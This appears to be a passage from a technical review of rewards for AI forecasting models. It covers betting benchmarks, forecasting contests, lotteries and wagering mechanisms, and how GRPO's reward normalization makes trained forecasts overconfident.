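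A handful of trades produced most of the 80% raw return, which falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades. The trial shows that the method can make money after fees and spreads, but a month of trading with $200 is weak evidence of what it would earn with larger sums or in the long run. Co-author Nicole Kagan also works at Kalshi Research.

### A season of football bets

KellyBench, the football betting test, requires an agent to do much more than forecast. Grady and colleagues gave each model a bankroll and historical match and player data, then took it through the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each matchday, the model could write and run code, see the bookmakers' odds, and bet on the result or the number of goals. It then received the results and new data. They ran each of the five models five times.

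| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The last column compares the models' probabilities with the market's on the bets they placed. All five models forecast worse than the market, which the researchers consider the main reason for the losses.

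Poor betting made the losses larger. In seven runs, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it to place bets. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly stakes, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining bankroll on a single match. If profit were the training reward, an agent that forecast well but mistyped a stake would receive a very low reward, and the update would make its good forecast less likely along with the typing error.

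The surrounding task can greatly affect a model's profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two thirds of its bankroll on average here, but it was among the most profitable models in Gu and colleagues' simulation, where a program converted its forecasts into bets. The two tests also used different events and prices, so the conversion can't explain the whole difference.

A small loss doesn't necessarily mean good forecasts either. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season. This sensibly protected the bankroll, but after that point the return contained almost no information about the model's probabilities.

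The researchers also recruited people and gave each a week to build betting models. A specialist with two years' experience of football models made a 5.1% return on 39 bets, and an AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. The specialist's own probabilities implied a 38% chance that those 39 bets would lose money overall.

The bookmakers' margin makes it hard to profit, and results from a single season depend a lot on chance. The models may also have seen the match results in their training data. GPT-5.4 recalled one score in its reasoning, although it then followed its statistical model as instructed. Grady and colleagues tested existing models and did not train any on the KellyBench reward, so their results don't show how well a change in log wealth works as a training signal.

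### From forecasts to trades

To measure the effect of the trading rule, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, took archived forecasts and prices from an agent that had traded on Polymarket and replayed them under five trading rules. The Brier loss in the table covers only the resolved markets that each rule traded.

| Trading rule | Trades | Brier loss | Return on stake |
|---|---|---|---|
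| $10 on every forecast with an apparent advantage | 58 | 0.329 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, stakes in proportion to the advantage | 58 | 0.329 | −55.5% |
| $10, only if the advantage exceeds 5 points | 48 | 0.302 | −9.3% |
| $10, after filters for risk and data quality | 42 | 0.258 | −4.7% |
| Same filters, quarter-Kelly stakes with limits | 42 | 0.258 | +15.9% |

Depending on the trading rule, the same forecasts could lose more than half the money staked or earn 15.9% (95% interval 3.8% to 30.0%). The forecasts' Brier losses were all worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, so the profit is no evidence of good probabilities.

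The second rule resembles Gu and colleagues' Brier-derived bet, but it makes the money staked, rather than the number of contracts, proportional to the disagreement with the market. Its heavy loss is consistent with their identity. Betting more on larger disagreements helps a forecaster who is more accurate than the market, but it increases the losses of one whose largest disagreements are its worst mistakes.

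The sample is small, and the replay valued some unresolved positions at their latest market price. Wang and colleagues also checked 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent. These and the 42 filtered trades together returned 5.9% with $10 on each trade, with an interval of −4.5% to 16.1%.

A correctness reward also fails to train good traders. *The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, stay flat or fall the next day. After training, the model's predictions were more accurate, but it earned less in simulated trading. According to Wang and colleagues, the most accurate agent in that study lost 14.8%.

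Jang and colleagues attribute this to a reward that ignores risk and the size of price movements. For example, a trader who gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 12% on the tenth has a hit rate of 90% but loses about 4% overall. Their test covered only one asset, so chance may explain part of the result. Rewarding profit would remove the mismatch between predicting labels correctly and making money, but it still wouldn't give the agent a reason to state honest probabilities.

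### How many bets a test needs

As a test, profit can reveal useful information sooner than a comparison of scores. Suppose contracts cost 0.50, the true chance is always 55%, and the forecaster honestly reports it. Each contract earns 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.50, so the average profit takes about 400 independent bets to reach two standard errors above zero. The gap between the forecaster's Brier score and the market's averages only 0.0025 per event and takes about 1,600 events to reach the same level.

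Few trading records contain that many independent bets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what a trader would have earned by trusting one exchange's prices and betting against another's. Someone who trusted Polymarket and traded on Kalshi would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contracts. In the governors' races, that strategy would have lost money, while the reverse would have made 23 cents per dollar. Contracts on one election tend to win or lose together, so even a 73% return may come from a few lucky results. The study also attributes one profit to the exchange's rules rather than to better forecasting.

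A designer can test a forecaster by having a program place a fixed, simple bet on each forecast and compute both the profit and the score gap. If both are positive over enough independent events, the forecasts are more accurate than the price and can make money at those prices. A positive profit with a negative score gap suggests that the forecasts are useful but exaggerated, like those of GPT-5.5 (B). The designer can then move them closer to the price or continue training on a proper scoring rule. If the agent will handle real money, its own trades need a separate test that includes fees, slippage and limits on its stakes.

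## Rewarding several forecasters: prizes, rankings and wagers

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event is 70% likely, and a single prize goes to the one with the best Brier score. If they all report 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 71% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of the prize rises to 70%. The change lowers their expected Brier reward by only 0.0001.

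The others have the same incentive, so the reports don't stay near 70%. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 100%, three report 0%, and none reports the probability they all believe. Each then wins 10% of the time and can't do better by changing their own report.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a second example, in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

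Real contestants do this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, run by the data science company Kaggle, told the company that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a rule picks the winner without using chance, it can't always make honesty strictly better than every other report. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many sets of outcomes on which a forecaster could win, so at least two different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

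### Picking the best of many models

A developer who scores many models on the same questions and keeps the best one is also running a contest. The entries may be checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Selection can favour exaggerated forecasts even though none of the forecasts are made strategically.

Suppose the test has five unrelated events, each with an even chance. An honest checkpoint reports 50% every time and has a Brier loss of 0.25. Twenty others have no more information but report 80% or 20% at random, which gives each an expected loss of 0.34. A random checkpoint beats the honest one if its forecasts are on the right side of 50% for at least four of the five events. Each has a 19% chance of doing so, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of the twenty will, in which case the developer keeps a worse forecaster than the honest one.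 With 100 events, the chance that any of the twenty beats the honest checkpoint falls to about 2%.

If the developer then trains the winner further and repeats the process on another small test, the selection works like a prize and makes the models' forecasts more extreme each time. The remedy is to use more independent questions.

Comparing each forecast's reward with the group's average, as GRPO does, doesn't have this effect. With eight samples, the difference from the average is 7/8 of the sample's own reward minus 1/8 of the sum of the other seven rewards. A forecast can't change the other rewards, so the honest report still has the highest expected difference. A forecast that scores slightly above the average gets almost no reward, whereas a prize is the same for any margin of victory.

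An algorithm that reinforced only the best of the eight samples would recreate the problem. The best forecast is always the highest one if the event happens and the lowest if it doesn't, so the forecasts in the middle would never be reinforced.

### What forecasting platforms reward

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, looked for such incentives on public forecasting sites. They simulated a Metaculus tournament with 30 other players and five questions about quantities. A forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the mean and spread of one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting the spread of two forecasts raised it to 17.3%. These were the best of many distortions, each simulated 5,000 times, so some of the gain may be luck. Distorting one forecast helped much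 less in tournaments with about ten or more questions.

Good Judgment Open, another site, had a fault in the score itself. It multiplied each forecaster's Brier loss by the fraction of the question's life during which they had a forecast in place. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't, the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecast held only for the first two weeks counts in full if the event happens, but for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. This is the mistake of weighting rewards by outcome. "Yes" counts 26 times as much as "no", so a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% does best by reporting 74%.

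The fix is to weight each day by the question's scheduled length, even if the question resolves early. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the problem and raised it during a US government forecasting tournament, where the other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for professional forecasters used a proper scoring rule.

Ranking forecasters by average score also affects which questions they answer. Someone with an average Brier loss of 0.09 should skip every question with a chance between 10% and 90%, even if they know the chance exactly, because an honest forecast would have an expected loss above 0.09. Adding up scores relative to the other forecasters instead encourages people to answer every question, even if they only copy the crowd's average forecast, because that forecast never scores worse than the crowd's average score.

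Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster said they had commented less over time, particularly in tournaments with cash prizes. Agents that compete for reward would have the same reason to withhold evidence from each other. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group according to the accuracy of its joint forecast.

### A lottery with honest odds

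If there can be only one prize, the organiser can draw the winner at random and let accuracy determine the odds. Witkowski and colleagues call their version ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. It works as follows for n forecasters and one event:

1. Each forecaster starts with a 1/n chance of winning.
2. After the event, the organiser gives each report a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier loss.
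3. The organiser adds 1/n times the gap between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others.
4. The organiser draws the winner with the resulting probabilities, which always add up to 1.

Suppose two forecasters report 70% and 50%. If the event happens, they score 0.91 and 0.75, so the first wins with probability 0.5 + 0.16/2 = 58%. If it doesn't, they score 0.51 and 0.75, and the first wins with probability 38%. If the first forecaster believes the event is 70% likely, they expect a 52% chance of winning, and any other report would lower it.

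Reporting honestly is a forecaster's best strategy whatever the others report, and even if they know more, because the forecaster can't change the part of its chance of winning that depends on the others' scores. As with other lottery payments, its attitude to risk doesn't matter.

Dividing each score by the total of all scores would also give winning probabilities that add up to 1, but the total depends on the outcome, so honest reporting no longer maximizes a forecaster's chance of winning. For example, if a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and the only rival reports 100%, reporting 80% instead of 50% raises the forecaster's chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

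With several events, the organiser averages each forecaster's winning probabilities across them. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if the events are related, and a more accurate forecaster always has a better chance of winning than a less accurate one. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of ten has at most a 20% chance of winning.

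A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It is truthful if forecasters regard the events as unrelated, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. To find the best of n forecasters with probability π, when the best leads the runner-up by an average score of Δ, it is enough to have

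m ≥ 2(n − 1)²/Δ² · log(2(n − 1)/(1 − π))

events. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always reports 70% while another always reports 50%. Their scores differ by 0.04 on average, and the formula asks for about 3,700 events to find the better one with 90% probability. For ten forecasters with the same lead, it asks for about 526,000.

The formula overestimates the number of events needed. In the two-forecaster case, a normal approximation gives about 1,000, but comparing total scores would take only about 35. The lottery's randomness makes it a poor way to compare finished models, which don't adjust their forecasts to win. The lottery makes sense when outside forecasters compete for something the organiser can't divide, such as a contract.

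The lottery needs a bounded score, so the unclipped log reward won't work. Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but they add that forecasters who care more about being known as the highest scorer than about the prize still have a reason to exaggerate. Keeping the winners anonymous would help.

### Forecasters who pay each other

An organiser who can divide the money doesn't need a lottery. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's 2004 rule, each forecaster receives their own proper score minus the average score of the others. These payments add up to zero, so the forecasters fund the rewards themselves. The rule is proper for the same reason as ELF, whose subtraction comes from it.

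*The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* compares this rule to a group of Kelly bettors who all bet at the same fixed odds. With the log score, the analogy is exact. Each forecaster receives the growth of their own bankroll minus the others' average growth, because the odds cancel in the subtraction.

In a *wagering mechanism*, forecasters also choose a stake, which is the most they can lose. Nicolas Lambert and colleagues introduced the *weighted-score* version in 2008. If forecaster i stakes wᵢ and earns a proper score sᵢ between 0 and 1, the profit is

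wᵢ × (sᵢ − average score of all forecasters, weighted by stake)

The table works this out for two forecasters who each stake 1.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a report of 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Score for a report of 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average score | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Profit of the first forecaster | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| Profit of the second forecaster | −0.08 | +0.12 |

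If the true probability is 70%, the first forecaster gains 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.02 on average. The second, who thinks the probability is 50%, also expects to gain 0.02. Both therefore have reason to take part, even though whatever one gains, the other loses.

Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, list the properties that Lambert and colleagues wanted in a mechanism. The operator should never gain or lose money, forecasters should do best by reporting honestly, and honest forecasters should never expect to lose by taking part. Profits shouldn't depend on who the forecasters are, and a forecaster who improves their own expected profit should never improve anyone else's. A forecaster should also gain nothing by splitting a stake among several accounts that make the same report. Lambert and colleagues proved that only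 weighted-score mechanisms meet their full list of conditions.

Even so, a forecaster who knows nothing can make money whenever the others disagree, as Yiling Chen and three co-authors showed in 2014. Suppose two forecasters report 50% and 90%, and a third reports 70%, each with a stake of 1. The third forecaster's score beats the average of the other two by 0.04 whatever happens, which gives a guaranteed profit of 0.027. This doesn't make honesty a worse choice for someone with information, but it takes money from the forecasters who supplied information. The 2014 paper proposes a different mechanism that removes the guaranteed profit, though the operator sometimes keeps part of the money.

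Forecasters also stake more than they can lose. In the example, each puts up 1 and can lose at most 0.12. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) raises the risk with a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning the whole pool equals their share of the ordinary payout. If the event happens, the first forecaster would ordinarily receive 1.08 of the pool of 2, so the lottery gives them a 54% chance of winning all of it.

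### Why forecasters bet everything or nothing

If the stakes reflected how much each forecaster knows, the operator could use them as weights for combining the forecasts. Under the weighted-score mechanism, they don't. A forecaster's expected profit is

A × wV/(w + V)

where w is the forecaster's stake, V is the total staked by the others, and A is the expected gap between the forecaster's score and the others' weighted average. In the example, A is 0.04, so a stake of 1 earns 0.02 and a stake of 10 earns 0.036. The fraction always rises with w. Someone who expects to beat the others should therefore stake as much as possible, and someone who doesn't should stake nothing. The stake reveals only whether A is positive.

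The fraction V/(w + V) can also distort reports if the others' stakes reveal information about the outcome. Suppose well-informed rivals stake a total of 3 when the event is going to happen and 1 when it isn't. For a forecaster who stakes 1, the fraction is 0.75 if the event happens and 0.5 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score therefore has more weight when the event happens, and a forecaster who believes 70% does best to report 78%. The usual proof of truthfulness rules this out by assuming that people "agree to disagree" and learn nothing from each other's choices. Witkowski and colleagues analyse a related scheme in which an expert who believes 80% does best to report 84%.

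### Making the stake match the advantage

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, fix both problems with a new family of payouts called WALLA. They have in mind language models from different companies, which may not share their private data and might exaggerate their confidence to gain influence. A forecaster with stake w and score s receives

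w × (s − b − c·w)

where the baseline b depends only on the other forecasters, and c is a positive constant that the operator chooses. For any positive stake, the report affects only s, which is a strictly proper score. The honest report is therefore best whatever the others do, and even if their choices carry information.

The last term is a penalty that grows with the square of the stake. If A is now the expected advantage over the baseline, the expected payout is A·w − c·w², which is highest at w = A/(2c). The best stake is therefore proportional to the expected advantage, and a forecaster who expects no advantage should stake nothing. With c = 1/2, as in the experiments, the forecaster who expects an advantage of 0.04 should stake 0.04.

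The operator can lose money under WALLA, but with scores between 0 and 1, the loss on a question is at most 1/(4c), no matter how many forecasters take part or how much they stake. At c = 1/2, the limit is 0.5. A larger c lowers the limit but also shrinks the stakes.

Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the others' scores, which still allows riskless profits. WALLA II uses the score of the others' stake-weighted average forecast, which prevents riskless profits but can let one forecaster's improvement raise another's payout.

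The researchers tested the idea with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the models fixed and trained only a small network for each one to set its stake from the model's internal state. The combined forecast was the stake-weighted average. The experiments therefore show whether models can learn when they have an advantage, but not whether the payout would train a model to report honest probabilities.

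In some tests, all the forecasters were copies of one model, and a randomly chosen copy saw helpful evidence on each question. PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about medical research, and the evidence was the abstract of the relevant paper. BayesX is an artificial forecasting task in which the evidence moves the correct probability from near 10% or 90% towards 50%. The other two columns are for multiple-choice tests that combined the four different models.

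| Weights for combining forecasts | PubMedQA accuracy, 4 copies | MedMCQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy | BayesX error, 4 copies | BayesX error, 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71.7% | 76.5% | 85.2% | 33 points | 41 points |
| Model's confidence | 79.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 44 points | 45 points |
| How predictable the model finds the prompt | 85.2% | 79.0% | 84.9% | 31 points | 40 points |
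| Central network that reads every model's state | 87.8% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 6 points | 8 points |
| WALLA I stakes | 87.0% | 81.2% | 86.8% | 9 points | 24 points |

The BayesX error is the average gap between the combined forecast and the correct probability. Weighting by confidence produced a large error because the copy with the evidence was the least confident. WALLA learned to give that copy the largest stake, but with twelve copies, the small stakes of the eleven uninformed ones added up to a considerable total.

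On the question-answering tests, WALLA came close to the central network even though it lacked access to every model's internal state, but its combined probabilities were less well calibrated. On MedMCQA, its calibration error was 0.076, compared with 0.022 for the central network. Combining the forecasts with a weighted geometric mean instead of an ordinary average cut WALLA's error to 0.021 but slightly reduced its accuracy.

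All four models also had negative average payouts on MMLU, although a forecaster who stakes optimally should never expect a loss. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the network to predict the stake that would have been best in hindsight for each question, with a minimum of zero. Suppose a forecaster reports 70%, the only rival reports 50%, and the true chance is 60%. The two have equal expected scores, so the best stake is zero. But the best stake in hindsight is 0.16 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the network would learn to stake about 0.10. Luo and colleagues note that their training target encourages models to keep taking part.

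Using this payout to train the forecasts as well as the stakes is risky. The payout multiplies the score by the stake, so a model that stakes nothing on hard questions gets no training signal for its forecasts on them. A safer approach is to train the forecasts with the ordinary Brier reward and use the payout only for the stakes.

### Forecasters who want to be chosen again

The same mathematics applies when the reward is influence. In *online learning*, a program receives forecasts from several experts each round, picks one expert at random to follow, and adjusts each expert's chance of being picked as results come in. An expert that wants to be followed may misreport to raise its chance of being picked in the next round.

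A common method cuts each expert's weight in proportion to its loss, then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) explain in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that this division spoils the incentive to report honestly, because the total depends on the outcome. The lottery that divides by total scores has the same fault.

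In 2020, Freeman and colleagues avoided the division by treating the current probabilities as stakes in a weighted-score mechanism:

new probability = old probability × (1 − η × (expert's loss − weighted average loss))

where η sets the speed of learning. With two experts at 50% each, Brier losses of 0.09 and 0.25, and η = 0.5, the new probabilities are 52% and 48%. They add up to 1 automatically, so honesty is the best report for an expert who cares only about the next round.

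Keeping the experts honest adds little to the program's loss if it receives every expert's forecast. The program's *regret*, its total loss beyond that of the best single expert, then grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, which is also the best possible rate with experts who are always honest. If the program receives only the forecast of the expert it follows, Freeman and colleagues could guarantee only a rate of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that bound is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the square root. Mortazavi and colleagues prove that the Freeman algorithm can't do better in the worst case, but another truthful algorithm might still reach the square-root rate.

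### Duplicate accounts and collusion

All these guarantees assume that each forecaster has one account. Sempere and Lawsen point out that on a leaderboard that ranks people by their score relative to others, someone can open puppet accounts and make terrible forecasts with them to raise the relative score of their main account. In ELF, entering twice can nearly double a forecaster's chance of winning the prize. If ten forecasters are equally accurate, one who enters twice raises their chance from 10% to 18%.

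Real stakes make puppet accounts more expensive, and the weighted-score mechanism removes the gain from splitting a stake among identical reports. WALLA has no such protection. If nobody else stakes anything on an event that is certain to happen, someone with two accounts can report 0% from the first with a stake of 0.001 and 100% from the second with a stake of 1. The second account's baseline is the first one's score of 0, so at c = 1/2 it receives 1 × (1 − 0 − 0.5) = 0.5. The first account loses about 0.001. The owner collects nearly the maximum subsidy and can repeat this on the next question. Stakes from independent forecasters would dilute the first account's effect on the baseline.

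Separate forecasters can also collude. If two of them believe 50% and 90%, they can both report 70% and share the proceeds. This raises their combined score by 0.08 whatever the outcome, so in a weighted-score mechanism with equal stakes, they gain a guaranteed extra 0.027 at a third participant's expense. The operator then receives two identical, dishonest reports and can't tell that the forecasters disagreed.

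## Keeping the training algorithm from distorting the reward

A proper reward can still train dishonest forecasts, because the training algorithm transforms the reward before using it. GRPO turns each forecast's reward into an *advantage*, a number that determines how strongly the update reinforces or suppresses that forecast. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which preserves the incentive to be honest, then divides by the standard deviation, which can make reporting certainty the best strategy.

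### What the division does

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model samples two forecasts, 75% and 85%. Both are too high, so the update should favour the lower one.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 75% | −0.0625 | −0.5625 | −0.2125 |
| Brier reward for 85% | −0.0225 | −0.7225 | −0.2325 |
| Advantage of 85%, average subtracted | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
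| Advantage of 85%, also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

After the subtraction alone, the 85% forecast has a negative average advantage, so training lowers the reports. The division makes that average positive, so training raises them instead. The Brier reward discourages exaggeration by making the loss of 0.08 four times the gain of 0.02, but the division makes the two equal.

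The same thing happens in larger groups whose forecasts are close together. Near 80%, the Brier reward changes with the report at a rate of 0.4 if the event happens and 1.6 if it doesn't, so the spread of rewards is proportional to 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Dividing by the spread has the same effect as weighting the reward by outcome. The report that the update favours is therefore

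(0.7/0.2) / (0.7/0.2 + 0.3/0.8) = 3.5/3.875 ≈ 90%

When the reports reach 90%, the spreads are proportional to 0.1 and 0.9, and the favoured report rises to about 95%. When the reports reach 95%, it rises to 98%. In general, the odds of the favoured report equal the odds of the belief multiplied by the odds of the current report. A belief of 70% has odds of 2.33, so the favoured report stays above the current reports until they reach 100%. Starting from honest forecasts doesn't prevent this, because the favoured report for a group near 70% is 84%.

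Choosing another scoring rule doesn't help either. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, the rates of gain and loss at a report r are in the ratio 1 − r to r, so in a narrow group the division gives the same advantages for the log reward, the Brier reward and minus absolute error. That is why the best report is 0% or 100%.

The distortion depends on how much the forecasts agree. If they are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the rewards have the same spread under either outcome, so dividing by it does no harm. The distortion appears as training brings the forecasts closer together.

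### Overconfidence in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compared ordinary GRPO with three alternatives, using the log reward in every case: GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, PPO, and RLOO, which compares each forecast's reward with the average of the other forecasts' rewards.

The first task used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own chance of "yes", drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was only a table of adjustable probabilities for choosing a report from 1% to 99% in each category. In the second task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The outcomes came from experiments with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the test used genes not in the training data.

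| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial task | Calibration error, gene task | AUROC, artificial task | AUROC, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the artificial task, ordinary GRPO ended up reporting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. A forecaster who always did this would have an expected calibration error of 0.24, almost exactly the measured figure. AUROC fell because the reports no longer distinguished a 55% category from a 95% one. Accuracy was 75% with all four algorithms, since ordinary GRPO's reports were still on the correct side of 50%. On the gene task, accuracy was 67% or 68%.

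The gene result may overstate the harm in practice. Under ordinary GRPO, the reward on validation questions began to fall early, but the evaluation used a late checkpoint to show where training would lead. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would probably have a less overconfident model.

Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, a step in PPO and GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. Even very tight limits caused no overconfidence on the artificial task. They calculated that the division should distort the Brier reward in a similar way, but did not train a model to test this.

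### Questions with several outcomes

Ye and colleagues did train with the Brier reward in *AlphaBet*, and they extended the theory to questions with more than two outcomes. In a large group of forecasts based on the same evidence, the division makes the update favour a probability for each outcome k that is proportional to

(chance of k) / (spread of the group's rewards when k happens)

A tiny constant added to the spread prevents division by zero. Training favours the honest report only if the spread is the same for every outcome.

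With several outcomes, the distortion can cause errors other than overconfidence, such as ranking the wrong outcome as most likely. Suppose three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the spread is 0.1 when the first happens and 0.2 when either of the others does, the favoured report is 67%, 20% and 13%. If those spreads are reversed, it is 33%, 40% and 27%, which puts the second outcome first. The spreads depend on the current forecasts, so the favoured report changes during training.

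Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under both the Brier and log rewards. The table covers all 3,188 test forecasts, with Brier losses on the original scale of 0 to 2.

| Training reward | Division by spread | Unusable answers | Brier loss | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
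| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

Removing the division improved both scores under both rewards. But with the Brier reward, about half of the 0.090 improvement in Brier loss comes from fewer unusable answers, each of which received the worst possible score. The two log-trained models gave similar numbers of unusable answers and differed by 0.092, so that comparison is better evidence that the forecasts themselves changed.

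Among only the cases where both models gave a usable forecast, the improvements were still statistically significant, but the differences in how often the top-ranked outcome occurred were not (p = 0.099 for the Brier reward and 0.114 for the log reward). Most of the harm was to calibration rather than discrimination, and it grew as training continued. A developer who monitored only the hit rate could easily have missed the harm.

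The theory doesn't fully describe this experiment, because the proof assumes that forecasts in the same group rest on the same evidence. Each agent searched for its own news, so the evidence often differed. In these runs the distortion did take the form of overconfidence.

### When one outcome is a poor guide

Removing the division restores the right average update, but a single update can still be far from that average. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and all the forecasts are near 65%. The average slope of the Brier reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.65) = 0.10, which pushes the forecasts up. For one event, though, the slope is +0.70 if it happens and −1.30 if it doesn't. The standard deviation is 0.92, so about 340 independent events of this kind are needed before the average slope is two standard errors above zero. Sampling more forecasts of the same event doesn't reduce this noise, because they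 all share one outcome.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) compared GRPO training on outcomes with training that rewarded only correct formatting. In most cases the noisy outcomes made the forecasts worse, and outcome training rarely did better than format training alone.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied the problem using American football. Their model estimates the chance, at a given point in a game, that the team with the ball will win. Training on the Brier reward made calibration worse, which they attribute to two causes. The result of one game is a noisy target, so the update pulls the forecast towards whichever team won. The update also changes the written reasoning that precedes the forecast, and over time that reasoning became incoherent.

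They address each cause separately. They replace the game's result with the share of past teams in a similar position that went on to win. They also prevent the update from changing the model's reasoning, either by having the model give a probability directly, without reasoning, or by applying the update only to the forecast. A 7-billion-parameter model that gave its forecasts directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

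However, a simple statistical table had the same Brier score as the trained model, so the language model added no accuracy on this task. The reward also limits what the model can learn. If the reward is minus the squared gap between the report and the past win rate, it is highest when the model reports that win rate. Adjusting the forecast for a quarterback's injury would therefore lower the reward if the table didn't record injuries. The method also needs many similar past cases, which don't exist for an election or a peace negotiation.

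A past win rate also gives each question a fixed target, so the spread of rewards no longer depends on chance, and dividing by that spread doesn't change which probability is best to report.

### How other teams handled noisy outcomes

Most forecasting questions have no such table, so developers have to learn from single outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier reward on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, sampling four forecasts per question. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the ranges 0–10% and 90–100%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

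The model trained with ordinary GRPO gave exactly 0% to events that were merely unlikely. It also once wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", although it had already written that it might have misunderstood the question. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, since some market questions have nearly certain answers.

Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break down into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text and for failing to explain the forecast, then trained on about 100,000 further questions that a language model generated from news and other data. GRPO without the division reached a Brier loss of 0.192 and a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the starting model. Market prices were still more accurate, with a Brier loss of 0.151.

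The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order. Repeating questions caused severe overfitting, because the model learned what had happened and could use that knowledge on other questions from the same period.

A second pass through the training questions isn't always harmful. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, goes through 1,024 questions twice and samples 32 forecasts for each. Its reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.75. On later questions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.800 before training, 0.826 after the first pass and 0.829 after the second. Its score fell to 0.807 in the middle of the second pass, so a single checkpoint is weak evidence of progress.

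Mantic also omitted the division when it trained GPT-OSS-120B, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic sampled eight forecasts per question, which was enough because two different forecasts nearly always get different Brier rewards. It used a batch size of 64 and found that larger batches tended to make training unstable, though the report gives no figures. This is surprising, since averaging over more questions per update should reduce the effect of luck.

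Bias can also arise because many training systems use one program to sample answers and another to update the weights. The two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, so the update treats some answers as more or less common than they were. Mantic reweighted the advantages to compensate.

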